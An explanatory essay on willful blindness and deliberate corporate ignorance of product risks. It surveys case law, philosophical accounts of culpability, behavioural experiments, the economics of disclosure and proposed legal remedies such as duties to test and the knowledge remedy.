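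The threshold for willful blindness also doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be. A 20% chance of a defect that would kill 1,000 people is far worse than a 90% chance of one that would scald a single cook, but a firm can be willfully blind only to the second. Recklessness is more sensitive to the stakes, because whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on what could go wrong.

The fact that the probability refers to also matters. A manufacturer may be almost certain that a complicated new product has at least one defect, while thinking each particular defect unlikely. Under Lord Scott's requirement that suspicion be directed at specific facts, an insurer or prosecutor cannot rely on that general belief. But a design can be defective even if it rarely causes harm. A firm that is 90% sure its lid will fail in one cooker out of 10,000 thinks it highly probable that the design is defective,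 even though any one customer will probably be safe.

Managers rarely write such percentages down, so courts usually have to infer them from conduct, as the Supreme Court did from Pentalpha's decision to copy the fryer. In a product case, engineers' warnings, complaints and quiet changes to the design could support the same kind of inference.

### Is skipping a test a deliberate action?

Firm B acted when it cancelled a scheduled test. Suppose instead that the managers of firm D think it 90% likely that their solvent causes cancer but never schedule a test. Firm D can argue that it only failed to act, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid knowing. The firm can also cite the standard jury instruction of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, which appears in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), a drug-money case. Under that instruction,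 jurors may not find that a defendant acted knowingly merely because he "failed to make an effort to discover the truth".

There are also good arguments that a failure to investigate can count as willful blindness. One of the appeals court rulings that *Global-Tech* cites in support of its two requirements describes a defendant as deliberately ignorant if she "intentionally failed to investigate". Jewell's own blindness consisted of leaving a compartment unexamined. If omissions never counted, the doctrine would not cover its best-known target, the smuggler who takes care not to look.

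In *The Gloria* (1935), an English shipping case, the judge, Branson, drew a more useful distinction. A court may treat an owner as a party to his ship's condition if he has reason to believe that the ship is unseaworthy and deliberately refrains from an examination that would turn the belief into knowledge, but not if he merely fails to take precautions against the possibility. Neither owner has examined the ship, but they differ in what they believed and whether they made a decision.

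On this approach, firm D is willfully blind if its managers discussed a test and decided against it because they feared the result, but not if the idea of testing never came up. This also seems the best reading of the American cases, though the Supreme Court has not adopted it. A strict distinction between actions and omissions would also produce odd results. If a company's policy is to test everything, someone has to take the action of signing an exemption before a product can skip its test. A company without a policy can stay equally ignorant by doing nothing, so under the strict distinction the company would be better off having no policy.

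#### Tests skipped for cost

Suppose firm D skipped the test because it would have cost $2 million. Willful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires the defendant to act *to avoid* learning the fact, and under *Sansregret* it requires him to decline to ask because he does not want to know. A manager who would have accepted the answer for free meets neither requirement. She may still be reckless, and at a 90% probability she may even count as knowing under the *Model Penal Code*, whatever her reason for not checking.

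But "cost" can mean the price of the test or the expense of a bad result, such as a recall or lost sales. A firm that avoids a test because of the second cost is trying not to know. A court can look at the sums involved to tell the two motives apart. Telling the lawyer about SEB's fryer would have cost Pentalpha nothing, so saving money could not explain its silence. Saving money is also a poor explanation if a test costs $3,000 and the firm routinely buys it for products it worries about less. It becomes believable if the test costs $2 million and the firm is small.

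Many firms will have skipped a test both to save money and to avoid learning the result. The "solely and entirely" wording in *Jewell* would protect them, because the price of the test would be part of the reason for their ignorance. The Ninth Circuit's current instruction omits those words and requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth".

### Can a jury convict someone who was only careless?

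American lawyers call the jury instruction on willful blindness the "ostrich instruction". Ira Robbins, a law professor, argued in *The Ostrich Instruction* (1990) that it allows juries to convict people of crimes that require knowledge when prosecutors have proved something less, perhaps only negligence. Jurors looking back at a disaster may ask why the defendant did not check, find no good answer, and conclude that he must have been avoiding the truth. Product cases seem especially prone to this mistake, because after an accident the need for the missing test looks obvious.

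Defenders of the instruction reply that the two elements rule this out, because a negligent person has failed to notice the risk and so cannot have believed it highly probable. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Judges are also supposed to screen cases. In a 1993 ruling about drugs in a suitcase, which a Vermont Legislature document quotes, another federal appeals court held that a trial judge may give the instruction only if a rational juror could find both elements beyond reasonable doubt.

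This is a good answer on negligence, at least as the law is written, but a weaker one on recklessness, because a "substantial risk" and a "high probability" differ only in degree and nobody gives jurors a number for either. The safeguards also depend on somebody applying them. In *Global-Tech*, the trial judge had not told the jury about the two-part test, which did not yet exist in that form. Pentalpha asked to be allowed to seek a new trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused because the company had not challenged the jury instructions in the appeals court. No jury ever found both elements, and the justices decided only that one could have done so on the evidence.

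Courts continue to approve the instruction. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its use against a chiropractor who had defrauded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026). Among other things, she had billed for a temporary adhesive pain device under the code for surgically implanted ones. Looking up a billing code takes minutes, so never doing it raises the suspicion that a person preferred not to know. A firm's failure to commission a cancer study, which can take years, is much weaker evidence that it preferred not to know.

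## Whether choosing not to know is as blameworthy as knowing

The willful blindness doctrine rests on the equal culpability thesis, the claim that people who choose not to know are as culpable as those who know. If the thesis holds for companies, then firm B, which cancelled its cancer test, behaved as badly as firm A, which hid a positive result. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, complained that courts and scholars often asserted the thesis but seldom defended it. On the main accounts since then, the thesis is true of some people who choose not to know and false of others.

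### The argument in three steps

The case for punishing blindness as knowledge runs like this:

1. Some willfully ignorant people do not know the fact that makes their conduct criminal.
2. They are nonetheless as culpable as people who do the same thing knowingly.
3. If someone lacks a mental state that a crime requires, but is as culpable as a person who has it, courts may treat them as having it.

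Husak and Callender use an example to show that willfully ignorant people can lack knowledge. Smith and Jones each have a gem and correctly believe, on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't try it because he would rather not find out. If Smith doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, then neither does Jones, because refusing a test cannot give him the information that the test would have provided. By the same reasoning, firm B knows no more about its solvent than a firm that has the same suspicions but no way to test them.

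They add that many willfully ignorant people do know, because whatever scared them away from looking can be enough evidence. If firm B's managers had overheard toxicologists discussing tumours in animals given the solvent, a critic might be able to accuse the managers of plain concealment.

They also argue that people can be willfully ignorant of something they think improbable. Suppose three tourists each agree to carry a suitcase for a suspicious stranger, knowing that two of the three cases are empty. Each tourist thinks he is probably not carrying drugs. The one who is caught would not count as willfully ignorant under the Supreme Court's test, which requires belief in a high probability, but he seems hardly less blameworthy than a tourist who took the only suitcase on offer. Sarch agrees that a 30–40% suspicion can be enough, and thinks the threshold may depend on how much harm is at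 stake. If so, a firm that sees a one-in-three chance that its product will kill people might be willfully ignorant in the moral sense, even though it would be at most reckless under the law.

#### As culpable as whom?

Whether willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge depends on which knowing wrongdoer we compare it with. Sarch describes a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud that she knows about. She is guilty, but not very culpable. If courts could treat willfully ignorant people as knowing wrongdoers just because they were as culpable as the least culpable person a court could convict, the same logic would let courts punish a slightly careless accountant as a knowing accomplice to his client's fraud, because he is about as culpable as the secretary. Sarch therefore compares people who differ only in that one knows the fact and the other is willfully ignorant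 of it. The right comparison for firm B is a firm that sells the same solvent to the same customers for the same profit after seeing the positive result.

Husak and Callender found only one explicit argument that choosing not to know is as blameworthy as knowing. Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote a criminal law textbook, had pointed out that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. Husak and Callender replied that this shows only that the willfully ignorant are dishonest, and dishonest people are not all equally culpable. They suspended judgement on whether the two are equally blameworthy because nobody had a good theory of how to measure culpability. They guessed that some willfully ignorant people would turn out to be as culpable as those who know, some less and a few more.

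One of their reasons for leniency does not apply to companies. Most of their cases concerned drug couriers, and they thought only people with a minor part in a crime could realistically stay ignorant of it, since the organiser has to know what he is organising. In a large company, the people at the top may find ignorance easiest, because their subordinates handle the details. Sarch's main example is the chief executive of a car maker, CarCo, who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to mention the matter again and to avoid discussing it with engineers.

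#### From culpability to punishment

Even if choosing not to know is as blameworthy as knowing, it doesn't follow that courts may punish both as the same crime. An assassin who misses may be as culpable as one who kills, but convicting him of murder would violate the principle of legality, under which the state may punish people only for what the law already prohibits. Husak and Callender think courts also violate this principle when they convict someone who lacked the knowledge a crime requires. Simons (2022) thinks the willful blindness doctrine is justifiable in principle but problematic in practice, and criticises judges for assuming, with little examination, that it fits what legislators intended.

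Legislators can fix this by writing the doctrine into statutes, as Congress did in a 1988 drug law that mentions an owner's "willful blindness". Sarch accepts that remedy, provided that the culpability matches what the legislature was aiming at in kind as well as degree. Cheating on a spouse may be as bad as some frauds, but it cannot substitute for the knowledge that fraud requires. None of this matters to a customer or journalist judging a company's conduct outside court, who only has to decide whether firm B behaved as badly as a firm that knew.

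### Foxes and ostriches

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) distinguishes two characters whom the law treats alike. The fox plans to do wrong and arranges his own ignorance so that he can deny it later. The ostrich has no such plan but cannot face the truth.

Luban's 2007 chapter of the same name opens with a lawyer who avoided learning about his clients' fraud. Goodman and Weissman ran a computer leasing company and borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars against forged leases. An unsuspecting law firm closed the loans for them. After nearly ten years, their accountant discovered the fraud and wrote the firm a detailed warning, which his own lawyer tried to hand to Joseph Hutner, the lead partner. Hutner did not want to see it and wanted the accountant to take it back. The two clients brought in more than half of his firm's annual billings. Luban has some sympathy for the impulse. Hutner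 can hardly be blamed for the loans his firm had closed in good faith, but he would be easier to blame for any it closed after he refused the letter. A manufacturer's blame changes in much the same way after its first serious complaint.

How blameworthy someone is for choosing not to know depends partly on what they would have done if they had known. Suppose that firm B's solvent does cause cancer, and that a manager cancelled the test that would have shown it. One kind of manager, a fox, has already decided to sell whatever the result, and wants to be able to testify that he never saw one. He is surely as culpable as a manager who reads the result and sells anyway, and arguably more so, because he has also planned to thwart the courts. Another kind, an ostrich, would also have sold the solvent if she had known, but with a worse conscience. She has little more excuse than the fox, because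 knowing would not have changed what she did.

A manager who avoids learning whether her solvent causes cancer, but who would have withdrawn it had she known that it did, seems less blameworthy than a manager who sells what he knows is a carcinogen. She took a risk with her customers' lives to avoid a hard decision, which is bad, but she has not shown, as he has, that she will accept their cancers for money.

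Yet of the three decisions, only hers made a difference to the customers. They would have been safe if she had run the test, but would have fallen ill even if the fox had run it. It is therefore most useful to compel her to test, but a regulator who thinks only about blame may overlook her because she deserves the least.

A court also has trouble using the distinction, because every defendant will claim that he would have stopped had he known. A firm's record sometimes helps. The claim is believable if the firm has withdrawn other products after bad results, but if it kept selling them, its managers seem more likely to have carried on even if they had known.

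### Good reasons not to ask

Some people stay ignorant for respectable reasons. Luban notes that criminal defence lawyers rarely ask their clients "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems eager to confess. In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman (2009) argues that a defence lawyer who suspects that his client will commit perjury and a doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain may both be justified in not finding out. The lawyer owes his client a defence, and a doctor who treated every patient in pain with suspicion would fail the honest ones.

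These cases are difficult for Husak and Callender's definition of willful ignorance, which requires that a person has a well-founded suspicion, neglects "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for checking it, and wants to stay ignorant to escape blame or liability. The lawyer can meet all three conditions, since he avoids the truth partly to protect himself from the charge of knowingly presenting false testimony. Hellman proposes instead that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is not itself justified. A drug courier is still culpable under this test, because he has no good reason for leaving the suitcase shut.

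Hellman also argues that an account based on recklessness cannot distinguish the lawyer from the courier. This argument seems weaker, because only an *unjustifiable* risk is reckless, and a defender of the account could say the lawyer's risk is justified. Sarch notes that Hellman concedes her opponents have a response.

Sarch's own account starts from a duty to inform oneself. As the *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains, a person who suspects an incriminating fact, such as that the trainers they are buying are stolen, has a duty to find out more. Someone who ignores the suspicion and goes ahead does two things wrong, first breaching the duty and then acting recklessly. As Webster summarises it in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, the resulting thesis is that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if they are culpable enough for breaching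 the duty.

On Sarch's account, choosing not to know is as culpable as knowing only if breaching the duty to inquire adds enough culpability to make up the difference. Suppose that selling a dangerous solvent recklessly scores 6 on a scale of culpability and selling it knowingly scores 9. The breach must then add at least 3. A minor breach, such as putting off a difficult inquiry by a week, would not add that much, but refusing an easy inquiry for no good reason might. Nobody has such a scale, which was Husak and Callender's complaint. Sarch's account identifies what a court should weigh, but it leaves a good deal to the court's judgement.

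Hellman and Sarch will often agree in practice, since a person with a good reason not to ask has probably not breached a duty to ask. They can differ when someone skips a trivial inquiry for a poor reason. Under Hellman's test, that ignorance is culpable, but Sarch would still ask whether the breach was serious enough to make it as blameworthy as knowing.

### What this means for a skipped safety test

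A manufacturer has a stronger duty to inquire than most of the people in these examples, because it chose to sell the product, it profits from the risk, and its customers usually cannot run the test themselves. It also lacks the defence lawyer's excuse that a prosecutor has the job of exposing a lying witness. If firm B cancels its cancer study, there may be nobody else who will do one.

A firm that suspects its solvent causes cancer can still have good reasons not to test it. The only informative study might require giving the solvent to volunteers, or the available test might be too unreliable to be useful. On Hellman's account, such reasons would make the firm's ignorance innocent. Continuing to sell the solvent might still be blameworthy, because the managers suspect that it causes cancer. Even if the firm cannot test the solvent, it can warn customers of the suspicion or stop selling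 it.

Fear of lawsuits is a bad reason for firm B not to test the solvent. A positive result would expose the firm to liability because it would show that the solvent was hurting people, and customers would want to know that.

Willful ignorance is harder to judge when the motive is to save money. On Husak and Callender's definition, CarCo's chief executive is not willfully ignorant if he stayed ignorant only to save money for the headquarters, since he was not trying to escape blame. Sarch rejects the requirement of a bad motive and counts him as willfully ignorant. This seems right, because his motive makes no difference to the people who breathe the fumes.

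Husak and Callender's requirement that the means of checking be "quick" also suits couriers better than manufacturers. Opening a suitcase takes a minute, but a cancer study can take years, so firm B might fall outside their definition. However, a courier has the suitcase for a day, while a firm may sell a solvent for decades, and a two-year study is not slow relative to that period.

Some firms never decide against testing but keep putting it off. Sarch doesn't count ignorance as willful if the person meant to investigate and forgot, but he argues that *repeatedly* and recklessly preserving one's ignorance can be as culpable as knowing. A firm that is aware of the risk and postpones the same test every year for ten years would plausibly fit that description.

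On balance, if firm B's managers had serious suspicions about the solvent, could reasonably have tested it and had no good reason not to, the firm is about as culpable as one that knew. The best argument for blaming the managers less is that they would have withdrawn the solvent if they had known.

### The moral wiggle room experiment

Psychologists and economists have measured how often people avoid inconvenient facts, and whether they would have behaved better if they had known them. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) gave up a dollar to pick option B, the fair split.

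Other participants played a version that hid the stranger's payoffs. They knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, and that the stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both players. They could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Fourteen of the 32 choosers (44%) did not click. Of the 16 whose strangers would in fact get $1 from A and $5 from B, only six (38%) chose B.

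The fall from 74% to 38% suggests that many people will give up an extra dollar to be fair if they have to know the facts, but will take it if they can avoid finding out. They behave like the ostrich who would have withdrawn the solvent. The groups were small, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled experiments of this type with 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. If the avoiders account for the whole difference, roughly two in five of them (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous had they known, and the rest would have been selfish anyway.

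The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically, probably because generous people are more inclined to look. Comparing people who looked with people who didn't could therefore misstate the effect of ignorance. The researchers concluded that the results fit the idea that people use ignorance as an excuse so they can keep a good opinion of themselves. But some participants may just have been too lazy or inattentive to click.

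The 40% figure is not an estimate of how many companies avoid safety tests. The participants were individuals deciding alone about a few dollars, and they could learn the missing fact with a click. A company decides through committees, a test may cost millions, and lawyers may advise on how a bad result would affect a court case. Committees could make avoidance more common because each member feels less responsible, but the worry that a court or newspaper will later ask why the company didn't test could make it less common. Nobody in the laboratory had that worry. The participants also had weaker suspicions than firm B. They thought there was a 50% chance that the selfish option would hurt the stranger, who would be only $4 worse off.

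The experiments are better evidence about the people who work in companies. They show that many people avoid unwelcome facts even when they could learn them for free and without legal risk. So even if a manager had no financial reason to cancel a test, an investigator can't conclude that the manager wanted to know the result. The experiments also suggest that companies could cheaply guard against this avoidance by sending test results to managers automatically instead of waiting for them to ask.

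## Why firms gain from not testing

Even a manager who is willing to hear bad news may have a good commercial reason to cancel a test. Economists have worked out when a firm gains from not knowing the result. Much depends on how buyers interpret the firm's silence and how much harm a bad result would do to a firm that has it.

### When silence gives a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that hiding bad news should not work. In a simple example, the expected harm to a buyer from many different solvents, measured in money, ranges evenly from 0 to 8, and each maker knows its own figure and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 4, so any maker with a lower figure can charge more by publishing. The remaining solvents then average 6, so makers with figures between 4 and 6 publish too. The average among the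 rest rises to 7, then 7.5, and so on, until only the maker of the most harmful solvent is silent and buyers can infer that its solvent is the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked reliably, governments would not need disclosure laws.

Unravelling requires buyers to be sure that the firm knows its product's quality. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, models a market where buyers can't be sure because some tests are inconclusive. A firm without a usable result labels its product "quality unknown", and a firm with a poor result can use the same label and claim that it never ran the test. Firms can hide poor results this way even when few tests are inconclusive. If a share p of tests is inconclusive and quality is uniformly distributed, the model implies that firms hide the worst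 √p/(1 + √p) of the results they get. That is a third of them when a quarter of tests are inconclusive, and 9% when one test in a hundred is.

Ronald Dye made a similar argument in 1985 about managers who may or may not have news for investors, and accounting scholars usually credit the idea to him. In the solvent example, firm A can hide its positive cancer test because buyers may think the firm never tested.

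Golding doubted that a firm could solve the problem by building a reputation for publishing everything. Buyers would pay such a firm extra for products labelled "quality unknown", and the higher price would tempt it to use that label for a few products it knew were bad.

### What a test is worth

A firm must also decide whether to test, and a disclosure law can change its decision. Suppose buyers will pay 10 for a solvent, minus the harm they expect from it. The harm is either 0 or 8, with equal probability, and a firm can find out which only by testing. Suppose also that production costs nothing and nobody can sue.

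Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. Out of 100 firms, 25 find that their solvent is harmless, publish the result and earn 10 each. The other 75 stay silent. Of these, 50 didn't test, and their solvents do an average harm of 4. The other 25 tested and found a harm of 8. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect a harm of (50 × 4 + 25 × 8)/75 = 5.33 and pay 4.67. A firm that found harm would earn only 2 if it published, so it gains 2.67 by staying silent. A firm that tests earns either 10 or 4.67, an average of 7.33. A firm that doesn't test earns 4.67, so a test is worth 2.67.

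If the law instead makes firms publish every result, buyers can infer that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect a harm of 4 and pay 6. A firm that tests earns either 10 or 2, which also averages 6. Testing therefore gains a firm nothing on average, and no firm will test if it costs anything. Buyers then see no test results, whereas under voluntary disclosure they saw those of the 25 firms with good news.

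Finally, suppose a firm that knowingly sells the harmful version also expects to pay 3 in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Selling would bring in 2 and cost 3, so the firm withdraws the solvent and earns nothing. A firm that tests now earns either 10 or 0, an average of 5, while a firm that doesn't test still earns 6. A firm would therefore refuse even a free test.

| Situation | Average earnings with a test | Earnings without a test | Value of a test |
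|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, half the firms testing | 7.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mandatory disclosure plus punitive damages of 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Mandatory disclosure, but buyers assume untested solvents are safe | 6 | 10 | −4 |

In the last row, buyers no longer reason carefully about silence. If they assume an untested solvent is harmless, they pay the full 10 for it, and a test can only lower the price. This row may be the most realistic for household products, because consumers readily assume that products are safe.

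Under voluntary disclosure, the value of a test also depends on how many other firms test. If a share s of firms test, buyers expect a harm of 4/(1 − s/2) from a silent firm. A test is worth half that amount, which is 2 when nobody else tests and 4 when everybody does. If a test costs 3, an industry where nobody tests will stay that way, and so will an industry where everybody tests. Golding's model likewise has several stable levels of testing.

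#### What the example leaves out

All the buyers in the example are alike, and they would still pay 2 for a solvent they knew was harmful. A test therefore changes the price but not who buys, so it does society no good. Real buyers differ, and some would stop buying if they knew the product was harmful.

The punitive damages are also artificial, because a firm that had warned every buyer might well avoid them. But the 3 can stand for any cost that falls only on firms with a bad result, such as lawsuits from people who bought the solvent before the test.

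The firms in the example have no idea whether their solvent is harmful until they test it. But Firm B's managers already thought their solvent probably caused cancer, so they had more reason than an average firm to expect a bad result. If buyers understood this, they would treat a missing test as a warning sign, and not testing would be less profitable.

### Polinsky and Shavell's results

The fuller model behind this example comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Their buyers value the product differently, each firm has its own cost of testing, and a firm can adjust its price once it knows the harm. They prove five propositions:

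1. Under mandatory disclosure without liability, firms publish whatever they learn, and buyers treat an untested product as average. A firm tests if the cost is no more than E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where h is the harm and π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know h. In words, this is the average profit from knowing the harm minus the profit from selling a product that buyers think is average.
2. Under voluntary disclosure without liability, a firm publishes only if its product's harm is below what buyers expect from a silent firm. Buyers expect more harm from a silent firm than from an average one.
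3. A test is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, but either rule can be better for society.
4. If firms are liable only for negligence in making the product, they take the care that the law requires and so avoid liability. The first three results still hold.
5. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm however careful they were, the two disclosure rules are equivalent.

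In the worked example, a test became worthless under mandatory disclosure because earnings fell in a straight line as harm rose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can adjust their price and output to the test result, so testing keeps some value. A disclosure law makes testing less attractive to these firms, but they may still test.

Disclosure laws can still raise social welfare in this model. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, and its harm is 4 or 6. A test costs 0.2 at half the firms and 1 at the others. If there is an 80% chance that the harm is 4, the same firms test under either rule, so the only difference is that mandatory disclosure also tells buyers when a test finds that the harm is 6. Social welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure.

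If the chance that the harm is 4 falls to 25%, a test is worth 0.175 under mandatory disclosure, and no firm runs one. Under voluntary disclosure a test is worth 0.218, so half the firms test, and those with good results attract buyers who would otherwise have stayed away. Voluntary disclosure does slightly better overall, at 0.163 compared with 0.15. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each regime is better.

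Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has a test result. Otherwise a disclosure law would be unenforceable, and a firm with bad results could claim it had never tested. They assume that private auditors cannot find this out, which matters because honest firms without results would like to prove that they have none. They admit some tension between the two assumptions, but point out that the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

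Regulators could instead require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would be best if regulators could do it perfectly, but regulators often don't know which tests are worth their cost. For instance, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

#### Why strict liability looks like a solution

Under strict liability, buyers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm, so they don't care whether the product is risky, and a firm with bad news gains nothing by hiding it. Ignorance doesn't save the firm money either, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. It still has some reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate its liability costs and set its price. That incentive may be weaker or stronger than is best for society.

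All this depends on injured people collecting compensation. People hurt by a faulty pressure cooker often can, but someone who gets cancer 20 years after using a solvent has to prove that the solvent caused it.

### Why courts and regulators reward ignorance

In a 1997 article on toxic products, Wagner argues that it is rational for firms to choose ignorance. Plaintiffs must prove causation, and a study that finds a danger would give their lawyers the evidence they lack. A careful firm also cannot count on much benefit from testing, because the courts do not reliably protect a manufacturer that has run an exemplary testing programme.

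The argument applies mainly to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. Wagner makes exceptions for immediate injuries and for very rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance. A maker of pressure cookers therefore has less to gain from ignorance than a maker of solvents, because the cause of a burn is usually obvious without epidemiological studies.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, extends the argument to environmental regulation. Most American environmental laws do not require firms to study the effects of their pollution or products, and a firm that volunteers unfavorable findings is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. The EPA needs evidence before it can regulate, so a firm that produces evidence may be helping the agency to restrict that firm.

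*Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) describes how firms gained from not testing under the Toxic Substances Control Act. To make a firm test a chemical already on the market, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, which could take two to ten years. The EPA usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test data. By 2010 it had required tests of fewer than 200 chemicals. Makers of new chemicals had to submit any data they held but did not have to produce any, and only 15% of their notices included health and safety test data. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

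In a 1998 study of about 3,000 chemicals that firms made or imported in the largest volumes, the EPA found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7%. Firms may have skipped these tests for reasons other than fear of the results. Lin notes that testing is expensive, that no study can show a chemical is completely safe, and that buyers tend to discount a manufacturer's claims of safety. Even a firm that was not worried about lawsuits might therefore decide that a toxicity study was a poor investment. To learn why a particular firm did not test, an investigator needs evidence about that firm.

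### Making ignorance cost more

In the third row of the table, testing lowers a firm's average earnings by 1. A court or legislature could make a free test worth running only by making ignorance cost the firm more than 1 or by reducing the cost of knowing.

Wagner's 1997 proposal does the first. As Lahav (2020) summarises it in *The Knowledge Remedy*, the law would set a minimum amount of testing, perhaps two short laboratory studies. If a manufacturer had not done this testing and a plaintiff could show that the product was a biologically plausible cause of their illness, the court would presume that it was the actual cause. If the manufacturer had done the testing, the plaintiff would have to prove causation in the usual way.

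This would give firm B a strong reason to go ahead with testing. It would also give every firm a reason to do only the minimum, and two short studies could easily miss a cancer that takes decades to develop. A higher minimum would catch more dangers, but it could drive some useful low-volume chemicals off the market because their sales would not cover the cost of testing.

In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), the law professor Margaret Berger proposed that plaintiffs should no longer have to prove general causation. This is the requirement to show that a substance can cause a disease, as distinct from showing that it made the plaintiff ill. Firms would instead be liable for failing to develop and share important information about their products' risks. They would no longer gain from ignorance, because a missing study would not protect them.

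There is a moral case for Berger's rule. Firm B behaved just as badly even if its solvent turns out to be harmless, because its managers did not know that when they cancelled the test. But tort damages are supposed to compensate people for harm the defendant did to them. If a million people use a harmless solvent, many of them will get cancer anyway, and under Berger's rule the manufacturer might have to pay them.

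The silicone breast implant cases show that this danger is real. Lahav says there was evidence that Dow Corning had hidden information about leaks from its implants. Women sued, claiming that the silicone had caused autoimmune disease, and the company went bankrupt. Studies in the 1990s did not find a link to the disease, though some later ones found an association. Courts applying a rule that punished secrecy would not have had to wait for the science, but they should have waited for it before compensating the women for their illness.

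Schachtman Law's *Cancel Causation*, a hostile blog post about Berger's work, claims that such proposals replace causation with "normative feelings". *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the courts' traditional requirements at greater length. These critics are right that failing to test a product is not evidence that it made anyone ill, but they still need another way to stop firms profiting from the missing evidence.

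### Ordering the missing test

A court could instead make the firm pay for the test. Lin proposes allowing this before anyone has proved an injury, by treating a failure to test as a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as the right to clean air. State officials have traditionally brought such cases to get an order stopping the interference. Under Lin's proposal, the interference would be exposing the public to inadequately tested chemicals.

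Lin acknowledges that this goes beyond existing precedents. Many courts also require the defendant to control whatever is causing the nuisance, a requirement that has defeated most public nuisance suits against makers of handguns and lead paint, who no longer controlled the products they had sold. The objection seems weaker here because a solvent maker can still commission a study of a solvent it has sold, while a paint company can't easily remove old paint from other people's houses. A court would also have to decide which chemicals need testing and how much testing is enough, which regulators already find difficult.

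Lahav's "knowledge remedy" is narrower. A court would order a defendant to fund independent research if there was evidence of wrongdoing, such as creating a dangerous condition, and the plaintiff could not prove the case because no party had both the means and the incentive to produce the necessary information.

The model is the litigation over PFOA, the Teflon chemical for which DuPont did not report blood test results to the EPA. Residents near DuPont's West Virginia plant sued over their drinking water. A trial court ordered DuPont to pay for blood tests, but an appeals court reversed the order because each side normally pays to prove its own case. DuPont later settled and agreed to fund a study, which Lahav says cost $107 million. Researchers collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people.

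The settlement also fixed the consequences of the result in advance. If independent scientists found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont would concede that the chemical could cause it. If they found none, the residents would give up their claims. After the scientists announced their six probable links, about 3,500 people brought injury suits. Before the study, the evidence on birth defects had included seven exposed workers, two of whose children had defects, a sample far too small to settle anything.

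Wagner's later article on deliberate ignorance builds on Lahav's idea. Wagner argues that companies need such pressure because they sometimes find it cheaper to control the research than to stop a profitable but harmful activity.

#### Objections to the knowledge remedy

Lahav concedes that the knowledge remedy could discourage early testing. A firm that expects to pay for a study only if somebody sues and finds evidence of misconduct may delay testing and keep selling in the meantime. Lahav thinks Wagner's presumption would be better in an ideal world, and offers the knowledge remedy as second best because courts have not adopted an adequate duty to test. The remedy would also make sick plaintiffs, including some who would have won without the study, wait years for its results.

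John Goldberg, reviewing the article for Jotwell, made the more basic objection that a remedy normally follows proof of a wrong, whereas here the plaintiff wants the remedy because they cannot yet prove one. Lahav compares the remedy to medical monitoring, where courts make defendants pay for check-ups for people they exposed to a toxic substance. Goldberg replied that in those cases the court already knows the substance can cause the disease. He thought Lahav might really be arguing for a new right. If so, a legislature or court should say openly what firms owe the people they expose, and a duty to test would be the natural candidate.

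Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) disputes the facts behind the idea. It objects that Lahav assumes the products injured the plaintiffs, which is what the plaintiffs have to prove. It also points out that plaintiffs and their lawyers have paid for studies in several mass lawsuits, and that some research is cheap. Denmark and Sweden, for example, have national health databases that researchers can search for links between an exposure and a disease.

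The first objection is fair against anyone who treats untested products as harmful, but not against a remedy meant to find out whether they are. The point about cost is good for medicines, because health databases can record who took them. Those databases are much less likely to record who used a solvent at work or drank contaminated water. Lahav notes that in the PFOA case, DuPont controlled the only laboratory that could test blood for the chemical, so the residents could not have bought an independent study even with the money.

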